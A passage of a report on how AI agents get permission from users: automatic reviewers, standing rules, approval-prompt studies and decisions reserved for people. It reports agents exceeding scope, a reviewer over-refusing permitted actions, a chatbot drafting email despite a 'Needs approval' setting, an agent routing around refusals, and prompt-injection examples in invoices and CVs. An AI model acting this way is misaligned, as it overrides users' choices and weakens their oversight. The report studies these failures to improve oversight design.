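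Stronger reviewer models did not help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more out-of-scope actions than before. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

The main problem was that the reviewers hadn't been told the rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but the benchmark allowed it to delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved. The wedding traveller's request to "clear the old travel emails" also doesn't specify which emails are off limits.

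Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its scope, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a certain person and project. The reviewers now approved 8 to 26 per cent of the out-of-scope actions and blocked only 2 or 3 per cent of the permitted ones. When the agents ran the tasks again with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These figures are a best case, because the researchers took the sentences from the benchmark's answers, while a real user has to think of the right restriction. Still, they suggest that a short standing rule can improve automatic review more than a stronger model can.

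A reviewer can also fail to enforce limits that the user has set through earlier approvals. Li and colleagues replayed 50 work sessions from six developers, in which 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. Claude Code's auto mode stopped six of them, and Conleash caught 278. In one session, the user had approved work in one project, and auto mode let the agent delete a folder in another because the deletion was an ordinary file operation. The comparison favours Conleash, since Li and colleagues used its definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted. They acknowledge that auto mode has a different purpose, to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves.

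### Comparing the approaches

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research systems from 2024 to 2026 that let users influence an agent's permissions. They sorted them by how the user specifies a rule, how the system derives its internal version, and how it enforces that version. For the spending rule, the user might type "ask me about anything over £30", a model might translate this into "amount > 30", and ordinary software might then check each payment. The systems discussed above differ in which of these steps they leave to a model:

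| System | What the user does | Where the internal rule comes from | What checks an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Writes rules or describes the task | The user's rules, or a model's reading of the task | Ordinary software |
| Conleash | Picks a boundary or writes a prohibition | The user's choice, or a model's translation | Ordinary software, after a model has described the call |
| MiniScope | Accepts or refuses a set of scopes | A calculation from the agent's plan | Ordinary software |
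| Wu and colleagues' assistant | Answers some early requests | A model's prediction | Not part of the design |
| Automatic reviewer | Makes a request | A model's reading of the request | A model |

Michael and Roesner looked in particular for low user effort, formally defined rules, and enforcement that always gives the same result for the same action. Twelve of the 21 systems keep effort low, 11 have formal rules and 12 have predictable enforcement. Michael and Roesner judge that none fully combines all three, though they see no technical reason why a system couldn't.

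Progent may be closer than this suggests. Michael and Roesner classify it as a system whose users write structured rules, which takes effort. But in Shi and colleagues' main tests a model writes the rules, so the user has little to do, and the rules are still formal and enforced predictably. The remaining difficulty is that the model may misunderstand what the user wants, and the software would then enforce the wrong rules just as reliably.

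The systems are hard to rank because each team mostly chose its own tests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed criteria in the field and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

Users also need to be able to change or revoke a permission later, but only six of the 21 research systems clearly let them. Commercial products generally did better, but when Michael and Roesner tested five of them in late May and early June 2026, they found that users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, could not withdraw a session's access to a folder within the app. New sessions started without that access, but old ones still had it if the user returned to them.

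The products also gave users different degrees of control over automatic review. Codex had a clear switch for it, which was off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in a session. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when its setting was "Needs approval". Its stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen that setting would reasonably have expected to be asked. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July, so it may have changed since.

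Automatic review has since become the default in at least one major product. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, not just some as before. Users can choose another mode, and a project's files can't turn auto mode on by themselves. But users who keep the default now rely on an automatic reviewer from their first session, and the default doesn't prompt them to state the scope of a request, even though stating it made the biggest difference in Yang and colleagues' tests.

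## What people do when an agent asks them

Standing rules and automatic review both reduce how many questions users must answer, in the hope that they will answer the rest more carefully. In August 2026, Yan tested whether they do with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant tidied an inbox, arranged a ride to the airport and finished some travel plans. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were part of the assigned task. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

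Yan compared three designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, an automatic reviewer let eight actions run and passed ten to the participant. In the third, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five routine actions outside these categories, such as looking up the journey time to the airport, ran without a question. Whenever participants had to decide, they saw the same plain description of the action.

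| | Approval of every action (34 people) | Automatic review (44) | Standing rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Overreach approved when the participant had to decide | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the standing-rules group late in recruitment, when assignment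 was no longer random, but the gaps were larger among the 94 participants from the randomised phase, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

### Why the rules protected so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. Only the other 26 rules settled the decision in advance. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing the task needed, yet 23 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know what "never" would block when they set the rule, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

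People mostly said yes when asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Even if participants had been asked about those 15 and refused them all, they would have blocked only 46 per cent of the overreach, less than either of the other groups.

The 67 per cent approval rate reflects the more permissive participants, because people who set "never" for a category got no questions about it. That can't explain the lower blocking rate, which already counts everything that a "never" rule stopped. Prompt fatigue is a poor explanation too, since the people who were asked the most questions refused the most overreach. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan didn't collect their reasons.

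People's earlier opinions were also a weak guide to what they did. Before the simulated day, participants said whether an assistant should ever do certain things, such as read their private messages uninvited. In 56 cases, the assistant later had to ask for approval, under an "ask" rule, to do something the participant had said it should never do. Participants approved 24 of these requests. Participants in all three groups nevertheless reported a strong sense of control.

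The rules reduced the number of questions from 18.0 to 10.9 per person but didn't reliably save time. The adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. Setting the rules took time, but that would matter less over weeks of use than over one short day.

### What one scripted day can't show

The session took about 11 minutes, and nobody's own money, messages or files were at risk. More than a third of the assistant's actions overreached, probably far more than would in a usable product. The three designs also differed in several ways, including who decided, when, and how many actions one decision covered, so the experiment can't show that writing their own rules makes people careless. The four categories may have been too broad, and people might choose "ask" less often if they could set a narrower rule, such as a £30 limit on food and transport.

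The comparison also makes automatic review look better than it is. Yan's reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, whereas the reviewers in Yang and colleagues' tests of coding agents approved more than half of the out-of-scope actions. Every block in Yan's automatic-review group was a participant's refusal, so the 54 per cent in the table reflects people's decisions.

The results are also hard to interpret because people may welcome actions they didn't ask for. When the assistant offered to make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, 30 of the 34 people asked to approve every action allowed it. Some had presumably noticed that the call was extra and liked the idea. About a third of that group approved a $25 lounge pass, and those approvals are just as ambiguous. Yan's figures show how often people refuse actions outside the task, which isn't the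 same as how often they notice a mistake.

### What practitioners say they do

Yan's participants were new to supervising an agent, unlike the software practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues. That study had 18 interviewees and 115 survey respondents, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Nearly all respondents (98.1 per cent) were more willing to grant an agent access if it was read-only, and 81.3 per cent were more willing if the access had clear limits. If the request did not suit the task, 67.3 per cent were less likely to grant it. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but the agent changed others as well.

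They judged risk more strictly than the designers of many products assume. About three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. Most (58.9 per cent) would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, so they could not use much of what consumer assistants now offer. When an agent asked to delete something, 69.2 per cent were less likely to permit it and 23.4 per cent never would. Reversibility helps to explain this. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable, but still preferred to do justified deletions personally. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the prompt state whether the user can undo the action, and how.

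Among respondents, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. These volunteers were describing their own behaviour, so they were probably less careful than they reported.

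Another interviewee refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Products would need to let people refuse either just the specific action or anything that achieves the same result.

### Approval rates and a planted danger

Records from Claude Code, a deployed product, suggest that people rarely refuse an agent's requests for permission. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands,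 which can do almost anything on a computer.

People also seem to require fewer approvals as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from an earlier Anthropic study, that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. A summary posted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, puts the figure for experienced users at more than 40 per cent. Those users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

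A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. If only three commands in a hundred should be refused, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 per cent. To find out whether users are paying attention, someone has to plant a request that users clearly ought to refuse.

To test whether people would refuse a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

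There are reasons to discount this result. Anthropic was arguing for automatic review as the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a disaster wouldn't have affected them. But they were professionals, they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were meant to be obvious. The effect is also very large. Of the 1,053 commands, the reviewer stopped 800 that the tester had approved, and the testers stopped six that the reviewer had let through.

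The comparison is less informative about people who check carefully. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic acknowledged that someone who checks every action would arguably lose protection by switching to the reviewer.

Attention may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Over seven months and 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22 per cent between each reviewer's first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of code written by people did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.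 But the agents may have improved, which would justify approving more and commenting less. The study is therefore consistent with prompt fatigue but can't establish it.

None of this is unique to agents. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, cite earlier findings that few Android users read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app, and that people accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. More encouragingly, research on browser warnings found that how well a warning worked depended strongly on its design. Some recent experiments test whether better design also helps with agents.

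### Asking less often

The simplest remedy is to ask fewer questions. Many become unnecessary if the agent runs in a sandbox, an environment where it can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent. Sandboxes suit coding better than errands, because a payment or an email has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

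Asking fewer questions may prevent the decline Anthropic saw over a session, in which the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17 to 5 per cent. It can't be expected to do much more, because testers missed about five dangerous commands in six even when they had seen few prompts. In Yan's study, too, people who were asked fewer questions did not refuse more.

It may help to ask about something larger than a single step, such as a plan. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests, so they were evidently reading the plans. But a user can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step.

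*When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested checkpoints placed partway through a task. Their positions were calculated by balancing the time each check takes against the time needed to find and redo a mistake later. With these checkpoints, the 48 participants finished in 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the checkpoints. The benefit came mainly from errors early in the task, where checkpoints saved about 29 per cent of the time. When errors came late, checkpoints slowed the work slightly. The study measured how quickly people corrected errors, and they had good reason to look for them because six of each participant's seven trials contained one. It therefore offers little guidance on whether people would notice a rare error, such as a traveller's only bad booking in a year.

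### Showing the consequences

Many prompts give people little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 105, the prompt was uninformative, for instance naming a script without showing what it would do.

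Hossain and colleagues tested how much it would help to give people more information. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The user can see the problem only by connecting the request with an earlier step.

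They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
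| The same facts, arranged to state the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly made better decisions when they had more information. It is less certain that stating the consequence helps when they already have a full log. Doing so improved decisions by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests whether or not the screen stated the consequence.

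At 33 seconds per decision, the 18 approvals in Yan's simulated day would take about ten minutes instead of less than two and a half, so this much attention makes sense only for a few critical actions. Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, but the researchers expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

### Interruptions, countdowns and undo

Interrupting people can help them notice trouble they don't expect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people complete realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV biased the agent's choice of candidate. Of those who saw a fixed safety notice, 8.6 per cent sensed that something was wrong, compared with 20.0 per cent of those who saw a reminder that stayed on the screen and 25.0 per cent of those who got alerts that interrupted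 their work.

The improvement depended on how easily people could check the agent's work. The alerts raised the share from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a search task, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent in a travel-planning task and from 9.3 to 15 per cent in an email task. The groups for single tasks were small, but the explanation is plausible, because someone who gets an alert while planning a trip still has to go through the itinerary to find the mistake. The alerts also led many people who saw one but missed the attack to trust the agent more.

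Delays have less evidence behind them. Yan proposes a short countdown in which the user can cancel a reversible action, and a chance to undo it afterwards. The experiment tested neither idea. A countdown also treats silence as consent, whereas a second confirmation requires the user to respond, so a countdown doesn't protect an inattentive user. That is acceptable for archiving an email but a bad idea for sending one.

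An undo option lets users skip checking an action beforehand, but they still have to check it while it can be reversed. Its value therefore depends on how well people review finished work.

### Watching and reviewing afterwards

Developers already rely a good deal on reviewing an agent's work afterwards. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

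People who watch an agent catch some problems. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with agents that operate websites containing manipulative designs, such as options meant to steer customers into a worse choice. Human supervision improved avoidance of these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because the supervisor stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But supervisors had to divide their attention between the agent's stated plan and its rapid actions on the screen, and they missed some of those actions. Constant watching also takes up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

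In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 programmers reviewed a coding agent's work after it was complete. The work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that the available checks didn't reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have caught few of these defects.

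A visible failure made people more alert, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after adjusting for that. The results suggest that one visible failure won't keep a user careful for weeks.

In Anthropic's experiment, review afterwards did better than the testers' prompts. But the programmers who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, and most people won't spend that long checking a hotel booking. Reviewing afterwards is also too late for a sent email or a non-refundable ticket. It works best when the person can undo the action, as with filing, editing and deleting to a recoverable folder.

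### What rate of noticing to assume

The rate at which people refused bad requests varied widely between studies, and much of the variation follows how common those requests were. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45 per cent of bad requests even with the plainest screen, when half of all requests were bad. Yan's participants refused 60 per cent of overreach when they decided on every action, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones and refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The studies differ in other ways too, but a competent agent makes few mistakes, so its users' situation is much closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

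Designers should assume that people notice about one serious mistake in ten when they see an ordinary approval prompt, and one in twenty after dozens of prompts. It is defensible to assume one in four for a rare confirmation that interrupts the user and states the consequence in a form they can check at a glance. That estimate rests mainly on the 25 per cent rate in *Are You Sure?*, and calls for caution because the rates were lower for travel and email, which are tasks consumers hand over to agents. People spending their own £600 may check more carefully than study participants do, but nobody has shown how much more.

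In the earlier example of the non-refundable ticket, confirmation stopped being the best option at 47 per cent, and the traveller did better to buy the ticket personally. Both assumptions are well below that figure. Buying the ticket personally only helps if the traveller does some of the thinking, such as choosing the dates, because pressing "buy" on a form that the agent has filled in is just another confirmation.

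A designer who wants to assume a higher rate can measure it much as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing consenting users a request they should refuse, which does nothing if they approve it.

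## Decisions that turn on who the person is or what they value

The case for people buying expensive tickets themselves would weaken if agents made fewer mistakes. But some writers argue that certain decisions should stay with the person however reliable the agent becomes, because they depend on personal attributes or on what the person values. If these writers are right, those decisions would belong in the category that Chinese regulators reserved for the user but left empty.

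### What "personal attributes" can mean

The phrase can refer to sensitive facts such as health, faith or sexuality, to a legal status such as marriage or parenthood, or to identity in a wider sense, including a person's convictions, tastes and plans. An agent can use any of these in a routine errand without deciding anything important:

| Meaning | Routine errand that uses it | Decision the person may want to keep |
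|---|---|---|
| Sensitive fact | Ordering a halal meal for a flight | Telling an employer about an illness |
| Legal status | Entering "married" on a visa form | Marrying, divorcing or adopting a child |
| Identity | Renewing a political magazine | Voting, changing career or joining a religion |

A rule that reserved every decision involving a personal attribute for the user would also cover the decisions in the middle column, so an agent could not order a meal on the user's behalf.

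The meal request could reveal the traveller's faith to the airline. A standing rule on who may receive such data handles that risk better than reserving the decision for the person, but it works only for facts the software identifies as sensitive. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn in *Designing Loyalty* that an agent with access to several services can infer illness, cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. It might then leave hotels with stairs off a list because of an illness the user never mentioned.

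Legal status is the easiest meaning to apply, because an official record shows when it changes. Identity is the hardest to apply because almost any choice, even the choice of a magazine, can express who someone is. The word therefore can't define a class of decisions without further argument.

### Deciding about a person and deciding for one

Data protection law already restricts some automated decisions, but mostly those an organisation makes about someone. Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their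 view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) similarly lets people ask for an explanation of an automated decision that may significantly affect their interests, and refuse to let a company decide by automated means alone. It also forbids unreasonable differences in price and requires personalised marketing to come with either an option that ignores personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse.

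Suppose an agent picks a lender for its user and applies for a loan, and the lender's software rejects the application. Article 22 was written for cases like this rejection, which is a decision about the user. It arguably also covers the agent's choice of lender, made on the user's behalf, since a loan agreement has legal effects on the user and the text doesn't require the other party to make the decision. But the user will often have consented explicitly, which leaves a right to intervention by a human at the company running the agent. Its staff probably know less than the agent does about what the user wanted.

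The Chinese definition fits agents a little better. According to China Justice Observer, article 73 defines automated decision-making as using computers to analyse and assess people's habits, hobbies, or financial, health and credit status, and making decisions on that basis. An assistant that learns its user's habits and then picks a hotel arguably does this. The user could refuse, but could also just stop using the assistant. Neither law helps much in working out which decisions a user who is happy to delegate should still make themselves.

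Article 22 could still change. It remains in force in the EU, while the UK has replaced it with articles 22A to 22D (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). The European Commission proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states dropped that change from an early draft. They agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*). Three-way EU negotiations come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

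### Acts the law requires in person

The law on human agents is more relevant here. Article 161 of China's Civil Code, in the translation on China Daily's website, lets people perform legal acts through an agent unless the law, an agreement between the parties or the nature of the act requires them to act themselves. For example, the Code requires couples to register their marriage in person. The cousin in the earlier wedding errand could therefore have someone else book the hall and write to the guests, but would have to register the marriage in person.

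England and Wales have a comparable list in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The Act lets others decide for people who lack the capacity to decide for themselves, but sections 27 to 29 make exceptions. Nobody may consent on another person's behalf to marriage, a civil partnership, sexual relations or an adoption order, or decide how that person votes. The Foundation for People with Learning Disabilities explains that this holds whether or not the person has capacity. The list also includes some treatment for mental disorder, but only because another Act regulates it.

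These exceptions can be harsh. Someone who lacks the capacity to consent to marriage cannot marry at all, because nobody else can consent for them. Lawmakers evidently thought this was better than letting someone else choose a marriage for them.

The list of decisions that the law reserves for the person is short. Attorneys and courts regularly make decisions about money, housing and medical treatment for people who can't. Making a will is a standard example of a personal act, but a court can make what the Legal Action Group calls a "statutory will" for an adult who lacks capacity. The law therefore gives limited support for reserving a long list of decisions for the user.

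It is unclear how these rules apply to software. Article 161 restricts acts through an agent, but *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law, argues that an AI system can't be a legal agent. If the system is merely a tool, as Zhai Wei argued at the Fudan seminar, then someone who uses it to submit a form is arguably acting in person, as they would be if they signed with a pen. A registrar can see whether the couple are present at a wedding, but a website can't easily tell who filled in a form. As more of these acts move online, the rule would have to require the person to make the decision, whoever or whatever submits the form.

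Two features of the legal model would also work well for AI agents. It lets others do the preparation, so a solicitor can draft a will and the client only has to decide on it and sign. Article 161 also lets the parties agree that someone must perform an act themselves, and an exam board or employer could use such a term to exclude agents. The model is stricter than Chi Cheng's proposal, which would let an agent handle even marriage after a separate confirmation.

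### The agent may not know what the person wants

The law gives a list but little explanation of what the items have in common. Four arguments might explain the connection, and a search for a flat can illustrate them.

Whether a flat is right for someone depends on what that person wants. An agent can learn this only from instructions, past choices and the behaviour of similar people. If the agent often misjudges what the person wants from such evidence, and the decision matters, the person should choose the flat. This recommendation depends on the agent often being wrong, which researchers can test.

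*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies in which a language model predicted each person's answers from that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions scored 0.748. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The full set of answers was more useful for predicting how people differed from one another, but the correlation between predicted and real answers was still only about 0.20.

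An assistant is more likely to have its user's messages than 500 survey answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models people's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently improve the answers. The models did best for people with average traits, which suggests that an agent's guesses will be least accurate for people with unusual tastes.

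A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, did better on a narrower task. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. The model matched 74 per cent of their later choices when it saw their earlier choices, and 71 per cent when it saw only their instructions. Seeing just two earlier choices worked as well as seeing the instructions. When people had to pick either the agent that saw their choices or the one that saw their instructions to act for them, they picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance.

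Getting one choice in four wrong is tolerable when choosing lunch but not when choosing a home. However, accuracy should be judged against how consistently people give the same answers themselves. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier test in which a model's accuracy was 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions twice. That implies that people matched their own earlier answers only about 82 per cent of the time.

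A serious reply to this argument comes from medicine, where someone must often decide for a patient who can't. The usual standard is substituted judgement, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains as making the decision the patient would have made. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* notes that relatives often guess wrongly and find the task very stressful. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes them as no more reliable than chance. If so, a model could be far from perfect and still predict patients' choices better than relatives do.

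In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that if a patient's emails and posts contain real evidence of what they wanted, people can read that evidence directly, in context. If there is no such evidence, the prediction rests on what similar people want but is presented as the patient's own view. The objection is even stronger for someone looking for a flat, because the agent can ask them what they want.

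This argument will lose force as predictions improve, except when people find out what they want only by looking, as they often do. Someone may be sure they need a second bedroom until they see a one-bedroom flat with a garden. They had no preference for the garden flat before the viewing, so even a perfect record of their past would not have contained it.

### Nobody may be able to show that the agent was wrong

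If an agent rents a flat that costs £200 a month more than the user's limit, anyone can check that it made a mistake, but only the user can judge whether it was wrong to choose a quiet flat over a sunny one. Delegation usually relies on someone being able to check the work, correct it and hold somebody responsible. Nobody but the user can do this when the user's own judgement is the only standard, so on this argument the user should decide.

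Under English law, the Court of Protection can decide whether someone has the capacity to marry, but according to the law firm Michelmores, it cannot decide whether a particular marriage is in that person's best interests. In medicine, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that there is often no medically superior treatment, so the choice depends on how the patient weighs the risks and benefits.

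To measure the agents' accuracy in their experiment, Ellis and Huang needed every participant to make the second set of choices personally. When a user delegates a choice, there is no personal choice to compare with the agent's, so neither the user nor the provider learns how often the agent's choice differs from what the user would have chosen.

An agent's disloyalty is also hard to detect when a choice depends on the user's taste. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent may favour products that earn its provider a commission. If the agent picks a flat from a partner's listings, the provider can always say that the flat seemed to suit the user.

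But people often let others decide matters of taste, such as when a chef chooses the menu or a friend chooses the film. If they don't enjoy it, they choose differently next time, so their reaction is a standard of sorts. This works when choices are small and frequent, so the argument is strongest for decisions that people make rarely and can't easily reverse. For those, even satisfaction afterwards is weak evidence that they chose well. A tenant who has lived in the quiet flat for a year may have come to like it, and might have come to like the sunny one just as much.

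### Some choices matter because the person makes them

The third argument is that the value of making some choices personally can outweigh the time saved by delegating them. These choices are like the letter to a bereaved friend, which would lose much of its value if an agent wrote it, however well.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes a strong case for keeping such decisions in *The Significance of Choice* (1988). He wants to choose the furniture and pictures for his own home and write his own lectures, even though a decorator or a talented student might do it better, because he wants the results to reflect his own taste and thinking. An agent that predicted his taste perfectly could choose the same furniture, but the result would show how well the agent predicts rather than what Scanlon chose for himself.

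People's stated preferences partly fit this view. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults to each rate nine of 45 scenarios. Participants who thought automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less of it automated, but privacy worries were not independently associated with how much automation they wanted. Participants were more willing to delegate travel and communication than mental health, physical health or work. Wheeler and colleagues also cite research in which people who published AI-written text felt less ownership of it. However, the scenarios were hypothetical, and a feeling of fulfilment isn't quite what Scanlon had in mind.

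*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment in which 20 students used the AI agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. They were bothered by the agent going beyond what they would have authorised, rather than by errors. The study calls this "delegation regret". The students may have minded losing control more than losing authorship, but either way a correct result did not satisfy them.

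Choosing to delegate is arguably also a choice. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), assesses autonomy over a large part of a person's life and considers it compatible with deciding to follow someone else's judgement. Someone who cares about music but not about furniture may express who they are by letting an agent furnish their flat. The value of people shaping their own lives is therefore a good reason to ensure they can keep a decision, but a weaker reason to forbid them from delegating it.

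The argument that a person who delegates is still the author of the outcome is weaker when the task is vague. Someone who tells an agent to "sort out the flat" has chosen to get help, but may not have realised that they were also letting the agent choose the length of the lease. To count as the author of the outcome, they would at least have to know which decisions the task includes.

### Repeated delegation may weaken judgement

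The fourth argument is that, over years, frequent delegation can weaken the judgement people need to supervise the agent and to make the decisions they keep for themselves. People maintain their judgement by using it, and delegation gives them fewer chances to do so. Someone whose agent has managed their money for ten years may be unable to tell whether its pension advice is sound. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use.

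The evidence for such a decline is thin so far. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* relies on Gerlich's survey of 666 people, in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking and handed more of their thinking to tools. A survey taken at one time can't show which came first, and people who dislike critical thinking may use AI more. Mateescu also acknowledges that the survey didn't study delegation to agents. Wheeler and colleagues cite a study in which knowledge workers with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, but people can put less effort into a task without losing the ability to do it.

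Some skills are also worth losing. Few people regret no longer doing long division, and they can spend the time they save learning something more useful. Judging what one wants is different, because someone out of practice at it has no equivalent of a calculator to check their answer against.

Even if the argument is right, we can't use it to choose which decisions to reserve for the person, because no single delegated choice does the damage. It supports regular practice at making decisions. A user might have the agent manage their savings but work through one investment decision a month from scratch before seeing what the agent would do.

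### A core that no consent can delegate

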